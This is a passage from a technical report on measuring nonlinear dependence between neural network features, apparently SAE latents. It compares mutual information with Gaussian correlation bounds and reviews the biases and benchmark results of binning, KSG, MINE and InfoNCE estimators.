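Gaussianisation removes the negative values but doesn't solve the problem. A binary variable has only two values, so no function of it alone can be Gaussian. The standard remedy, given in *Gaussian Lower Bound for the Information Bottleneck Limit* (Painsky and Tishby, 2017), is to scatter tied values at random over the range of quantiles they occupy. For a unit that is on 5% of the time, every "off" gets a random quantile below 0.95 and every "on" gets one above it. This preserves the MI, because the quantile still shows whether the unit was on.

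For the two units that always fire together, the scores have a correlation of only 0.22 because the random scatter within each range is independent. The Gaussian value is therefore 0.026 nats, and the excess rises from minus infinity to 0.173 nats. For the two units that never fire together, the correlation shrinks to −0.012 and almost all of the MI counts as excess. In both cases, the Gaussianised excess is positive even though correlation had already captured all of the dependence. The excess here measures how far an on/off variable is from Gaussian, and real latents have much of the same problem.

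### A straight line in part of the data

For continuous variables, errors in estimating mutual information can also distort the comparison. Foster and Grassberger applied their rank-based bound to the activity of 12,600 genes in human B lymphocytes, measured under 336 conditions. They used the nearest-neighbour estimator to estimate the mutual information between BCL6, a gene involved in cancer, and each of the other genes. Most pairs lay above the bound, which they took as a sign of important non-linear dependencies. A few fell below it, mostly where S was small, and they attributed these to errors in the estimator.

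They then plotted the two genes with the largest gaps, for which the absolute value of S was below 0.1 and the MI was above 0.3. The plots suggested two populations of cells with very different properties. Among the cells in which BCL6 was strongly active, the genes also had significant linear correlations. The gaps reflected real structure in the data, which was a mixture of groups rather than a single curve.

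Painsky and Tishby analyze an artificial mixture with a known answer. X is a standard Gaussian. On a randomly chosen half of the samples, Y equals X plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1. On the other half, Y is independent of X and drawn from a Gaussian with mean 10 and standard deviation 1. The two groups hardly overlap, so the value of Y shows which group a sample belongs to.

The MI between X and Y is 1.66 bits, the average of 3.33 bits in the first group, where they are jointly Gaussian, and zero in the second. The ordinary correlation is 0.098, because the distance between the groups inflates the variance of Y. Gaussianising Y raises the correlation to 0.288, which gives a bound of 0.063 bits. The excess after Gaussianising is therefore about 1.60 bits, or 96% of the MI.

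All of that information comes from a straight line. The average of Y given X is also a straight line, 5 + X/2, so no curve predicts Y from X better. The best prediction of X from Y follows Y in the first group and drops to zero in the second, so it is not linear. A researcher who read the excess as evidence of a curved relationship would be mistaken, and splitting the samples into two groups would explain far more than fitting a curve.

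Painsky and Tishby try to raise the bound with other transformations of each variable. Shifting the second group onto the first raises the correlation to 0.497 and the bound to 0.204 bits, but it also hides which group a sample came from, so the MI falls to 0.95 bits. They then search for the transformations that give the highest correlation while keeping both marginals Gaussian. The best they find give a correlation of 0.66 and a bound of 0.411 bits.

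Allowing transformations with non-Gaussian marginals raises the correlation only slightly. The highest correlation that any separate transformations of X and Y achieve is 0.703, which corresponds to 0.49 bits. Since the MI is 1.66 bits, no such transformations can make the pair jointly Gaussian without losing information. The large excess therefore comes from the mixture itself rather than from a poor choice of scale for X or Y.

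A bound based on curved predictions leads to the same figure. If X is Gaussian and η² is the share of its variance that the best curve in Y explains, then

I(X; Y) ≥ −½ ln(1 − η²).

This follows because the Gaussian has the most entropy of any distribution with a given variance, so the uncertainty left in X cannot exceed that of a Gaussian with the leftover variance. Bowsher and Voliotis develop bounds of this kind, which are at least as tight as those from correlation. In the mixture, the best curve explains just under half the variance of X, and the bound is again 0.49 bits. The remaining 1.17 bits come from Y determining X precisely in one group but not the other, a difference that a single average error does not capture.

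### Removing the linear fit instead

Smith avoids the Gaussian formula altogether. The method fits a least-squares line of Y on X, takes the residuals, and measures how much dependence on X is left in them. Smith objects to comparing the two MI values directly, because the residuals and Y have different distributions. The method therefore maps the residuals onto the distribution of Y, so that the smallest residual becomes the smallest value of Y and so on up. If Y′ is the result and I′ is its MI with X, then

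Λ = 1 − I′/I

is meant to be the proportion of the dependence that is linear.

Subtracting the line first has an advantage over using the raw excess when the marginals are not Gaussian. For the earlier noisy line, Y = X + N with ε = 0.1, the MI is 1.71 nats and the Gaussian value is 1.63, so the raw excess is 0.08 nats even though the relationship is a straight line plus independent noise. Subtracting the line leaves only the noise, so I′ is zero and Λ is 1, as they should be.

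The method also works with fits other than a line. For a variable that follows e^(0.3X) plus noise, Smith finds that Λ is 0.43 for a straight line, 0.84 for a quadratic and 0.98 for a cubic. Smith warns that the last figure doesn't mean the relationship is cubic, because a cubic approximates an exponential well.

I′ can exceed I, contrary to Smith's claim. Smith relies on the rule that processing a variable cannot add information, but that rule applies to functions of Y alone. A residual is Y minus a multiple of X, so it can contain information about X that Y does not.

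This method fails badly for the two units that never fire together. When X is on, Y is always off and the line predicts exactly zero, so the residual is 0. When X is off, the line predicts 0.053, so the residual is either −0.053 or 0.947. The residual therefore determines X completely, and its MI with X is 0.286 bits, compared with 0.0038 bits for Y itself. Removing the linear fit multiplies the dependence by about 75. Mapping the residuals onto the distribution of Y merges 0 and −0.053 and gives back Y exactly. Then I′ = I and Λ = 0, which implies that none of the dependence is linear, although correlation determines all of it.

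For continuous variables, the mapping does not change the MI because it is invertible, so the problem with the residuals remains. In Painsky and Tishby's mixture, the fitted line has a slope of ½. Subtracting X/2 removes only half of the slope in the first group and creates a dependence on X in the second group, where there was none. The remaining MI is 1.26 bits, so Λ is about 0.25. Smith's method would therefore label three-quarters of the dependence non-linear, even though the only relationship in the data is a straight line.

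A linear fit removes linear dependence cleanly when one line with independent noise describes all the data, but in that case there is no other dependence to find.

### Mutual information on the scale of correlation

Some of the difficulty in comparing MI with correlation is one of units. Solving the Gaussian formula for the correlation gives

R = √(1 − e^(−2I)),

with I in nats. R is the size of the correlation that a Gaussian pair would need in order to have the same MI. It is 0 for independent variables, approaches 1 as MI grows without limit, and equals |ρ| for a Gaussian pair. E. H. Linfoot proposed it in 1957 as an informational measure of correlation. R is larger than |ρ| exactly when the raw excess is positive.

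The examples look like this on both scales, with MI and excess in nats:

| Example | ρ | MI | Raw excess | Gaussianised excess | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian pair | 0.50 | 0.144 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Its exponentials (standard deviations of 2) | 0.12 | 0.144 | 0.137 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Filled disc | 0 | 0.145 | 0.145 | 0.145 | 0.50 |
| Spike with 1% outliers | 0.99 | 0.056 | −1.90 | 0.053 | 0.33 |
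| Two units always on together | 1 | 0.199 | −∞ | 0.173 | 0.57 |
| Two units never on together | −0.053 | 0.0026 | 0.0012 | 0.0026 | 0.07 |
| Line in half the samples | 0.098 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.95 |

R is easier to interpret than MI but has the same problems. It reaches 1 when continuous variables are perfectly dependent, but not when binary variables are. For example, two identical on/off units that are each on half the time have an R of only 0.87, because their MI cannot exceed ln 2.

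The gap between R and |ρ| also can't replace the excess, because the same excess produces different gaps at different values of ρ. An excess of 0.02 nats raises R from 0 to 0.20 when ρ is zero, but only from 0.900 to 0.904 when ρ is 0.9. Near zero, the square root magnifies small amounts of MI, including estimation errors. If an estimator returns 0.005 nats for two independent dimensions, R is 0.1, which looks like a weak but real relationship.

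## Estimating mutual information from continuous samples

The MI values so far were calculated from known distributions. A researcher has only a sample, say 10,000 pairs of activations from two feature dimensions, and has to estimate the MI from it.

Estimating correlation requires only the averages of X, Y, X², Y² and XY. For two independent dimensions, the sample correlation typically differs from zero by about 1/√N, which is 0.01 for N = 10,000. The mutual information computed from it under a Gaussian assumption is too high by about 1/(2N) on average, or 0.00005 nats.

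MI is the average of ln[p(x, y)/(p(x)p(y))], but a sample does not give us these densities. If no value repeats among the 10,000 pairs, each x occurs with exactly one y. Treating the observed frequencies as probabilities then makes X appear to determine Y, and the estimated MI is ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2 nats however X and Y are actually related. Every estimator therefore has to assume something about the density between the observed points. It can use that assumption to estimate the densities or to estimate their ratio directly.

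No assumption suits every scale of measurement. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) point out in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* that no estimator can match MI's invariance under every invertible change of the variables, and they therefore consider bias a more serious problem than variance.

### Binning

The oldest approach divides the range of each variable into B bins, which cuts the plane into B² cells. The plug-in estimator treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities:

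Î = Σ (n_ij/N) ln [ N n_ij / (n_i n_j) ].

Here n_ij is the number of points in cell (i, j), n_i and n_j are the totals for its row and column, and N is the sample size.

Even for independent variables, Î is almost always positive, because the counts scatter around their expected values and Î measures this scatter as dependence. The size of this bias follows from the errors in the plug-in entropies, which are too low because sampling makes frequencies more uneven than the underlying probabilities. For a cell with probability p, the frequency has variance p(1 − p)/N, which, given the curvature of −p ln p, lowers the cell's average contribution to the entropy by (1 − p)/(2N). Summed over m cells, the shortfall is (m − 1)/(2N).

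MI is H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y), and the joint entropy has by far the most cells. If all of them are well filled, the MI estimate is too high by

[(B² − 1) − 2(B − 1)]/(2N) = (B − 1)²/(2N) nats.

With 40 bins a side and 10,000 samples, the bias is 39²/20,000 = 0.076 nats, which is the MI of a Gaussian pair with a correlation of about 0.38. A researcher who binned two independent principal components this finely would find a correlation of zero and an apparent excess MI of 0.076 nats. Repeating the measurement on fresh text would not expose the error, because the estimate varies by only about 0.003 nats between samples. Ten times as much data would reduce the bias to 0.0076 nats, which still corresponds to a correlation of 0.12.

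The formula overstates the bias when many cells are empty. A common correction, named after Miller and Madow, counts only occupied cells. If m_XY cells of the grid, m_X bins of X and m_Y bins of Y contain at least one point, it subtracts

(m_XY − m_X − m_Y + 1)/(2N).

Two independent standard Gaussian dimensions, each divided into 40 equal-width bins between −4 and 4, give 1,600 cells. At N = 10,000, only about 740 of them are occupied, so the correction is 0.033 nats. The actual bias is about 0.05 nats, because a lone point in a cell where almost none were expected adds more to the estimate than the correction removes. Kraskov and colleagues also warn that the first correction term is often not enough. Bins with equal numbers of points avoid most of the empty cells when the dependence is weak.

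Using fewer bins reduces the bias but discards information. If we split both variables of a Gaussian pair with ρ = 0.5 at their medians, a third of the points fall in each of the two matching quadrants and a sixth in each of the others. The MI of the binned pair is 0.057 nats, compared with 0.144 for the unbinned pair. The filled disc, the noise-free circle and the Cauchy pair have exactly a quarter of their probability in each quadrant, so using two bins a side reduces their MI to zero.

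Binned MI also cannot exceed ln B, which limits how strong a dependence a coarse grid can register.

| Bins a side | Highest possible MI (nats) | Bias under independence at N = 10,000 (nats) | Gaussian correlation with that MI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.00005 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.004 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 3.00 | 0.018 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 3.69 | 0.076 | 0.38 |

Czyż and colleagues note that the estimate converges to the true MI only if the cells shrink as the sample grows and their number grows more slowly than N. This condition concerns the limit, so it doesn't determine how many bins to use for 10,000 activations. Some methods adapt the grid to the data. Czyż and colleagues describe one by Darbellay and Vajda that keeps splitting a cell until a chi-squared test no longer detects an uneven spread of points inside it.

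### The KSG estimator

The nearest-neighbour estimator of Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, usually called KSG, replaces the fixed grid with a neighbourhood around each point. The neighbourhoods are small where points are dense and large where they are sparse. Kraskov and colleagues give two versions, of which the first is simpler:

1. Choose a small whole number k.
2. For each point i, find its k-th nearest neighbour. The distance between two points is the larger of their differences in x and in y, so the neighbourhood is a square.
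3. Call the distance to that neighbour d_i. Count the other points whose x differs from x_i by strictly less than d_i, and call the count n_x. Count n_y in the same way.
4. Compute

I ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ⟨ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)⟩.

The angle brackets denote the average over all N points. The digamma function ψ(x) is close to log x for large x. Its values at positive whole numbers follow from ψ(1) ≈ −0.577 and ψ(n + 1) = ψ(n) + 1/n.

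The formula uses the fact that, for any density, the logarithm of the probability that a new point falls in the square around point i averages ψ(k) − ψ(N). If the density is constant across the square, this probability is the density times the area, (2d_i)², which gives an estimate of ln p(x_i, y_i). The strip of width 2d_i around x_i contains n_x other points, so the same reasoning gives an estimate of ln p(x_i) from ψ(n_x + 1) − ψ(N) and the strip's width. The y direction works the same way. When we subtract the two marginal estimates from the joint one, the widths cancel and only the digamma terms remain.

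KSG uses the same distance in all three entropy estimates. Estimating each entropy separately would use different distances, and Kraskov and colleagues expect that the errors would then not cancel.

Five points are enough to show the arithmetic, here with k = 1:

| Point | (x, y) | Nearest neighbour | d | n_x | n_y | ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 2) | B | 2 | 1 | 0 | −0.154 |
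| B | (1, 0) | A | 2 | 1 | 0 | −0.154 |
| C | (6, 8) | D | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.346 |
| D | (10, 11) | C | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.846 |
| E | (13, 6) | D | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1.346 |

Point C differs from D by 4 in x and 3 in y, so d = 4. No other point has an x strictly within 4 of C's, because D is exactly 4 away. Two points, D and E, have a y within 4 of C's.

The last column averages 0.446. With ψ(1) = −0.577 and ψ(5) = 1.506, the estimate is −0.577 + 1.506 − 0.446 = 0.48 nats. The correlation of the five points is 0.74, which gives a Gaussian value of 0.40 nats. Five points are far too few to draw any conclusion from the difference.

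Kraskov and colleagues ran KSG on very large numbers of simulated samples of independent variables with Gaussian, uniform, exponential and other distributions, and the average error was indistinguishable from zero each time. They conjectured that the estimator is exactly unbiased under independence but had no proof. Individual estimates still scatter around zero, and about half of them may be negative. The near-zero average error makes KSG much better than a 40-bin grid for checking whether two uncorrelated dimensions are independent, since the grid would return about 0.076 nats every time even if they were.

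The choice of k has a similar effect to the choice of bin width. *Evaluation of mutual information estimators on nonlinear dynamic systems* (2008) compares a large k to a small number of bins, though the comparison is loose because the neighbourhoods vary in size. Increasing k makes the estimates less variable but loses finer structure.

Since the method compares distances in x with distances in y, its result also depends on how the activations are scaled. Czyż and colleagues first standardise each variable to mean 0 and variance 1. They also tried Gaussianising the variables, which helped with heavy-tailed Student distributions. Gaussianising is also useful for computing the Gaussianised excess, because the MI estimate and the correlation then come from the same normal scores.

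### Why KSG underestimates strong dependence

The assumption of constant density fails when two variables are strongly dependent. The points then lie along a thin streak, and a square that reaches the k-th neighbour is mostly empty. KSG spreads the neighbours' probability over the whole square, so it underestimates the joint density along the streak and therefore the MI.

Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables*, turned this into a limit on what the method can return. They worked with KSG's second version, but the first has the same limit for a pair of scalars. The k-th neighbour lies on the edge of the square in one direction and inside it in the other. At least k − 1 points are therefore within range in the first direction and at least k in the second, so the estimate cannot exceed

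ψ(N) − ψ(k) − 1/k.

With N = 10,000 samples and k = 3, the estimate cannot exceed 7.95 nats. The estimator needs at least about e^(I − ε) samples, times a constant that depends on k, to come within ε of a true value I. Each additional nat of mutual information multiplies this minimum by e, or about 2.7.

Gao and colleagues found that KSG underestimates MI well before this bound is reached, although the number of samples it needs does grow at the predicted exponential rate. They say this matters little for telling independent variables from dependent ones. It matters more for an excess, because KSG can give a negative excess for strongly correlated Gaussian dimensions, whose true excess is zero, by underestimating their MI.

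To correct the KSG estimate, they fit a smaller, tilted rectangle to each neighbourhood. They run PCA on the k neighbours to find the direction of the streak, then compare the volume V̄ of a rectangle aligned with it to the volume V of KSG's upright rectangle. They subtract the average of ln(V̄/V) from the KSG estimate. A few points drawn from an even density can form a streak by chance, so they apply the correction only where V̄/V is below a threshold. In tests on noisy functions with 5,000 samples and k = 5, the KSG estimate levelled off as the noise shrank, while the corrected estimate kept rising.

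*Estimating Mutual Information by Local Gaussian Approximation* (2015) takes on the same problem with an estimator built on local likelihood density estimation.

### The Donsker–Varadhan bound and MINE

Neural estimators learn the density ratio instead of the densities. They rely on an inequality due to Donsker and Varadhan. For any function T(x, y) for which the averages exist,

I(X; Y) ≥ E_joint[T] − ln E_indep[e^T].

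The first average is over real pairs, and the second is over pairs whose x and y come from different tokens. Shuffling one of the two columns can produce these mismatched pairs.

Multiplying p(x)p(y) by e^T and rescaling the result to integrate to 1 gives a new density. The right-hand side of the inequality equals the MI minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the joint distribution from this density. The inequality holds because this divergence cannot be negative. The two sides are equal when T equals ln[p(x, y)/(p(x)p(y))] plus any constant.

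The two on/off latents A and B from the first table in this report show what happens with a restricted T. Suppose T has some value t when both latents are on and is zero otherwise. The bound becomes

0.05t − ln(1 + 0.01(e^t − 1)),

which is largest at t = 1.65, where it is 0.041 nats. The true MI is 0.063 nats. The rest is out of reach because this T cannot assign separate values to the other three cells.

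For Gaussianised data, the bound equals the Gaussian value when T is the log density ratio of a Gaussian pair with the same correlation as the data. A network therefore provides evidence of mutual information above the Gaussian value only if it finds a T that gives a higher bound.

MINE, which Belghazi and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a neural network T, known as the critic, to maximize the right-hand side. The bound holds for true averages, but Abdelaleem and colleagues note that the result is no longer a strict lower bound once a sample average replaces the expectation inside the logarithm. A few shuffled pairs with a large e^T can also dominate the second term, which makes the estimate highly variable. A related method, SMILE, limits the critic's values to a fixed range to reduce this variance.

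With finite data, the critic can also memorise the training pairs. Abdelaleem and colleagues found that the estimate on training pairs kept climbing past the true MI with no visible sign of overfitting, while the estimate on held-out pairs rose and then collapsed. They stop training when the held-out estimate peaks, but report the training estimate at that point. This works well in their tests, but the reported value is no longer a lower bound, because the critic was fitted to the same pairs used to compute it.

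### InfoNCE and its ceiling

InfoNCE, which van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2018, turns the estimate into a matching task. Take a batch of K pairs. For each x_i, the critic scores every y in the batch, and training pushes it to give the true partner y_i the highest score. The bound is

I(X; Y) ≥ ln K + E[ ln ( e^(T(x_i, y_i)) / Σ_j e^(T(x_i, y_j)) ) ].

The fraction is the share of the total score that goes to the true partner. It is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most zero, and the estimate cannot exceed ln K. With a batch of 128 pairs, the ceiling is 4.85 nats, or 7 bits. If the critic gives every candidate partner the same score, the fraction is 1/K and the estimate is zero.

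InfoNCE is more stable than MINE, but its estimate cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size. Abdelaleem and colleagues tested several estimators on sample pairs with a true MI of 8 bits, using batches of 128. InfoNCE levelled off near 7 bits, the limit for that batch size. SMILE, which has no such limit, overestimated the MI by a wide margin when the sample was large.

The ceiling matters little for most pairs of feature dimensions, because a Gaussian pair would need a correlation of about 0.99997 to reach 4.85 nats.

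### What a sample can certify

A larger batch raises the maximum MI that InfoNCE can estimate, but no method can guarantee an arbitrarily large MI from a limited sample. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) proves that any high-confidence lower bound that holds for every distribution can grow no faster than a multiple of ln N, where N is the number of samples.

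A lower bound on MI that is computed from N sampled pairs and valid for all distributions can hardly ever exceed 2 ln N + ln 100, which is 23 nats at N = 10,000. If we draw M = 100N² pairs from the true distribution, we can make a new distribution in which each pair on that list is equally likely. N draws from the list have about a 99.5% chance of containing no repeats, in which case they are indistinguishable from N draws from the true distribution. The bound must also be valid for the new distribution, whose MI is at most ln M = 2 ln N + ln 100.

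This limit applies to guarantees, so an estimator that makes stronger assumptions can return larger values. If the pair is Gaussian, the MI can be calculated from the correlation alone, however large the MI is. Numerical precision still becomes a problem. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, calculate that an error of 10⁻⁶ in the correlation, roughly the limit of single-precision arithmetic, already matters at an MI of about 6.6 nats.

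They also argue that the MI of some distributions is hard to estimate with any estimator. The log density ratio that MI averages may vary greatly from one sampled pair to the next, so even an average of the exact ratio over a sample has a sampling error. For a Gaussian pair, the standard deviation of the log ratio is |ρ|, so at ρ = 0.5 and N = 10,000 the standard error is 0.005 nats. The error is larger for distributions in which rare events contribute much of the MI. In the tests by Foresti and colleagues, this difficulty often led to bias, because the estimators failed to learn the highly variable parts of the distribution.

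### When to train a network for one pair

Nearest-neighbour estimators work well for a single pair of scalars, so there is rarely a good reason to train a critic. Foresti and colleagues found them more accurate than neural lower bounds in low dimensions, especially at high MI, and concluded that there is little practical reason to prefer the bounds there. With 10,000 samples of scalar pairs, the average error was 1.36 to 1.51 nats for MINE and 1.07 to 1.14 nats for InfoNCE, depending on network size. The tests covered true MI values up to 10 nats, and both methods do much better when MI is low, so these averages are a poor guide to their error on nearly independent pairs.

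KSG is also faster. *InfoNet* (Hu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.25 seconds for KSG on 5,000 pairs of values and 4.2 seconds for MINE with 2,000 training steps. A residual stream with 768 coordinates has 294,528 pairs of coordinates. At those speeds, estimating mutual information for every pair, one after another, would take about 20 hours with KSG and about 14 days with MINE.

The main reason to use a network that has already been trained is speed. InfoNet, proposed by Hu and colleagues, takes a sample as input and outputs a table of values for the critic, so it does not need training on each new pair of variables. Hu and colleagues trained it on simulated mixtures of up to 20 Gaussians, after replacing each variable by its quantiles. An estimate from 5,000 pairs of values took 0.013 seconds, or 0.003 in the fastest setting, which would cut the time for all pairs of the 768 coordinates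 to between 15 minutes and about an hour. InfoNet's accuracy depends on how closely real activations resemble the simulated mixtures, so a researcher could use it to screen many pairs and then check the interesting ones with KSG.

A trained critic is also worth considering if the estimate has to be differentiable, for example as part of another network's training objective, because neither binning nor KSG provides usable gradients. For a one-off measurement, another option is to fit a smooth parametric model to the pair, as GMM-MI does with a mixture of Gaussians.

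### Benchmark results

Czyż and colleagues ran the first broad comparison on distributions that are not Gaussian. They built 40 tasks with known MI, mostly below 2 nats, by transforming Gaussian and Student variables. They then tested nine estimators with 10,000 samples each. Most of the tasks with two scalar variables were easy, and KSG did well on these with few samples and no tuning.

They considered a sample size sufficient if the estimate fell between two-thirds and three-halves of the true value, which is too loose a standard for measuring an excess. One of their tasks is a Gaussian pair with ρ = 0.75 and an MI of 0.413 nats, for which the true excess is zero. Any estimate from 0.28 to 0.62 nats meets the standard, so the apparent excess could be anywhere from −0.14 to 0.21 nats.

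Heavy tails made MI harder to estimate even in few dimensions. As Czyż and colleagues lengthened the tails of a Gaussian distribution with an invertible transformation, which leaves the true MI unchanged, KSG and the neural estimators became less accurate. Student distributions were hard for every method, and shortening their tails helped only partly. Estimates from finite samples therefore lack the invariance that makes MI attractive in theory.

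Adding dimensions hurts KSG most when only a few of them are informative. In one set of tasks, only two pairs of coordinates were correlated and the rest were noise. KSG returned about 70% of the true MI when X and Y had 5 dimensions each, and about 10% when they had 25. The neural estimators remained stable because a critic can learn to ignore irrelevant coordinates, whereas KSG relies on distances between neighbours, which every coordinate affects.

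Abdelaleem and colleagues passed 10 hidden variables through random neural networks to produce X and Y, which had 500 dimensions each and shared 4 bits of information. InfoNCE recovered close to 4 bits from only 256 samples. With 100 hidden variables carrying the same 4 bits, it recovered only part of the information even from about 100,000 samples, and with 500 it failed altogether. The number of samples needed depended on the number of hidden variables, not on the 500 visible dimensions.

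They also tested pairs of handwritten digit images that showed the same digit but were otherwise unrelated. The true MI is the entropy of the digit, about 3.3 bits, and they estimated 3.13 ± 0.12 bits from 16,384 pairs. On one of the three-dimensional Student tasks from the earlier benchmark, with a true MI of 0.29 nats, their procedure gave 0.26 ± 0.03, compared with 0.20 for ordinary InfoNCE.

In 2026, Foresti and colleagues compared seven estimators and found "no universal winner". KSG did not finish on raw images within the time limit. But when a trained image network first compressed each image to 16 numbers, KSG's error was at most 0.01 for true mutual information values from 0 to 2.3, about as good as the best neural methods.

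Foresti and colleagues also found that KSG was most accurate with k = 1. On Gaussian data, its average error rose from 1.80 at k = 1 to 2.85 at k = 20. Czyż and colleagues used k = 10 and saw little change when they varied it. The results probably differ because Foresti and colleagues included much higher values of MI, where a larger neighbourhood makes the streak problem worse. A moderate k is better for two nearly independent dimensions, since there is no streak to resolve and the variance matters more.

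A researcher cannot use these benchmarks to determine the error on a particular pair of feature dimensions. Abdelaleem and colleagues recommend a check that does not require knowing the true MI. The researcher splits the data at random into two equal parts, then three, then four, and so on, estimates the MI on each part, and averages the estimates for each number of parts. If the average stays the same as the number of parts increases, the sample is large enough for that estimator. If the average changes linearly, they extend the line back to zero parts, which represents unlimited data. If it curves, they advise against trusting the estimate.

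The check also works for binning and KSG. With 10 bins a side and 10,000 independent pairs, the plug-in estimate averages 0.004 nats on the whole sample, 0.008 on halves and 0.012 on thirds, and a line through these values extrapolates to zero at infinite sample size. However, the check only detects errors that shrink as the sample grows. With two bins a side, the estimated MI of the filled disc would be close to zero on every subset, and the extrapolated value would be just as wrong.

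## Properties of neural activations that distort the estimates

Some properties of neural activations cause errors that more data does not remove, so comparing estimates from subsets of the sample does not reveal them. Many activations are exactly zero, a few are very large, some dimensions determine others, and low-precision storage rounds every value.

### Exact zeros

The activation of a ReLU neuron or an SAE latent has a distribution with a point mass at zero and a continuous part over the positive values.

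Two such dimensions still have a well-defined MI. In a small square around any point, we can divide the actual probability by the probability under independence. This ratio approaches a limit as the square shrinks, whether or not the point lies on the spike, and MI is the average logarithm of that limit. The separate entropies H(X), H(Y) and H(X, Y) are not well defined in this way, so an estimator that computes all three and combines them can fail completely.

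KSG avoids estimating the separate entropies but fails when many values are tied. For example, two independent latents that are each active on 10% of 10,000 tokens are both zero on about 8,100 tokens. At each of these tokens, the nearest neighbours are at distance zero. Standard KSG counts only points strictly closer than that, so n_x and n_y are both 0. With k = 3, each of these tokens contributes ψ(3) + ψ(10,000) − 2ψ(1) = 11.3 nats, and the estimate is about 9 nats when the true MI is zero. Some versions of KSG also count points at exactly that distance. Then n_x and n_y are both about 9,000, each of these tokens contributes −8.1 nats, and the estimate is about −6.5 nats.

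Gao, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Mutual Information for Discrete-Continuous Mixtures*, repair this with one extra rule. (They are a different group from the Gao and colleagues who corrected KSG for strong dependence.)

1. For each point, find the distance d to its k-th nearest neighbour, as in KSG.
2. If d is zero, replace k by the number of other points with exactly the same x and y. Otherwise keep k.
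3. Count the other points within d in x and within d in y, including those at exactly d.
4. Average ψ(k) + ln N − ln(n_x + 1) − ln(n_y + 1) over all points.

For the 8,100 tokens in the example, k becomes about 8,100 and the contribution is ln 8,100 + ln 10,000 − 2 ln 9,000 = 0, which is correct. The method reduces to the plug-in estimator on discrete data and to KSG on continuous data.

Gao and colleagues prove that the average estimate converges to the true MI under three conditions. The neighbour count k must grow with the sample size N, but slowly enough that k ln N / N goes to zero. Only finitely many points may have positive probability, which holds for two latents because (0, 0) is the only such point. The log ratio must have a finite mean absolute value, which rules out noise-free relationships between continuous variables.

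One test of the mixture estimator drew half the samples from a Gaussian pair with ρ = 0.9 and half from the four points (±1, ±1), with matching signs 90% of the time. Foresti and colleagues give a formula for such mixtures. If a sample's component can be identified from X alone and from Y alone, the MI is the weighted average of the components' MI plus the entropy of the choice between them. Here that is 0.415 + 0.184 + 0.693 = 1.29 nats, more than half of it from the choice. Over 250 trials, the mixture estimator was the only method whose error shrank as the sample grew. Binning left a quantisation error, and KSG's error did not shrink even when noise was added first to break ties. Tie-breaking noise should be far smaller than the gaps between active values, or it blurs the continuous part.

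Another test by Gao and colleagues adds extra zeros to a count. X is exponential, and Y is zero with probability 15% and otherwise a Poisson count with mean X. The true MI is about 0.230 nats, but they take it to be 0.256 nats, which is 85% of its value without the extra zeros. Their figure would be right if the extra zeros could be distinguished from those the Poisson distribution produces, but they can't be. The mixture estimator had the smallest error in this test, but the errors were measured from the incorrect 0.256 nats.

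The 2026 benchmark by Foresti and colleagues reports errors for two pairs in which one variable is discrete and the other continuous. In the first, Y is a Gaussian X rounded to discrete levels, with more levels where the chosen MI is higher. In the second, X is a random integer and Y is X plus uniform noise. With 10,000 samples, these were the average errors in nats:

| True MI | KSG, rounded Gaussian | KSG, integer plus noise | InfoNCE, rounded Gaussian | InfoNCE, integer plus noise |
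|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 2.02 | 1.94 |

KSG does well here because the continuous variable keeps every distance above zero. WKL, a nearest-neighbour method that estimates the entropies separately, had an error equal to the true MI at almost every level, as if it had always returned zero. Neither pair contains a variable with both a spike and a continuous part, so KSG's good results do not carry over to SAE latents.

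### Firing and magnitude

Even a correct MI for two latents combines two questions: whether they fire on the same tokens, and whether their sizes are related when they do. The chain rule for MI separates them. Let A be 1 when X is active and 0 otherwise, and let B do the same for Y. Since X determines A and Y determines B, adding A and B to the pair contributes no new information:

I(X; Y) = I(X, A; Y, B) = I(A; Y, B) + I(X; Y, B | A).

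Applying the chain rule to each part gives

I(X; Y) = I(A; B) + I(A; Y | B) + I(X; B | A) + I(X; Y | A, B).

The first term, I(A; B), depends only on whether X and Y fire. The term I(A; Y | B) measures the additional information that the size of Y provides about whether X fires. When Y is off, its size is always zero and adds no information, so this term equals P(B = 1) times the MI between A and Y on the tokens where Y is on. The term I(X; B | A) is the same with the roles of X and Y reversed. The last term measures dependence between the magnitudes only, and equals the probability that both latents are on times the MI between X and Y on those tokens.

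The two latents from the first table are each on for 100 of 1,000 tokens and both on for 50, so the firing term is 0.063 nats. Suppose Y is above 1 whenever X is also on and below 1 whenever Y is on alone. X is on for half of the tokens where Y is on, and the size of Y determines which half, so the second term is 0.1 × ln 2 = 0.069 nats. Suppose also that, when X is on, its size is independent of whether Y is on, and that the two sizes are jointly Gaussian with ρ = 0.5 on the 50 shared tokens. The last term is then 0.05 × 0.144 = 0.007 nats. Only 5% of the total of 0.139 nats comes from the relationship between magnitudes, which is what a researcher looking for a curve would want to measure.

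For sparser latents, the magnitudes on tokens where both fire usually contribute a negligible share of the MI. Two latents that fire independently, each on one token in 385, fire together on about one token in 148,000. Even if their magnitudes shared a full nat of information on those tokens, this would add only 0.000007 nats to the MI. Collecting 100 joint activations would take about 15 million tokens.

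Estimating the terms separately is therefore better than reporting the total. A plug-in estimate from the two-by-two table is enough for I(A; B), because its bias is negligible with so few cells. Ordinary KSG works for the magnitudes on jointly active tokens, where there are no ties at zero. The Gaussian value also makes most sense when the correlation is computed on those tokens.

Restricting the data to tokens where both latents are active can itself create dependence. If an SAE keeps only the few largest latents on each token, whether one latent is kept depends on the sizes of the others, so two latents that were independent before this selection may be dependent after it.

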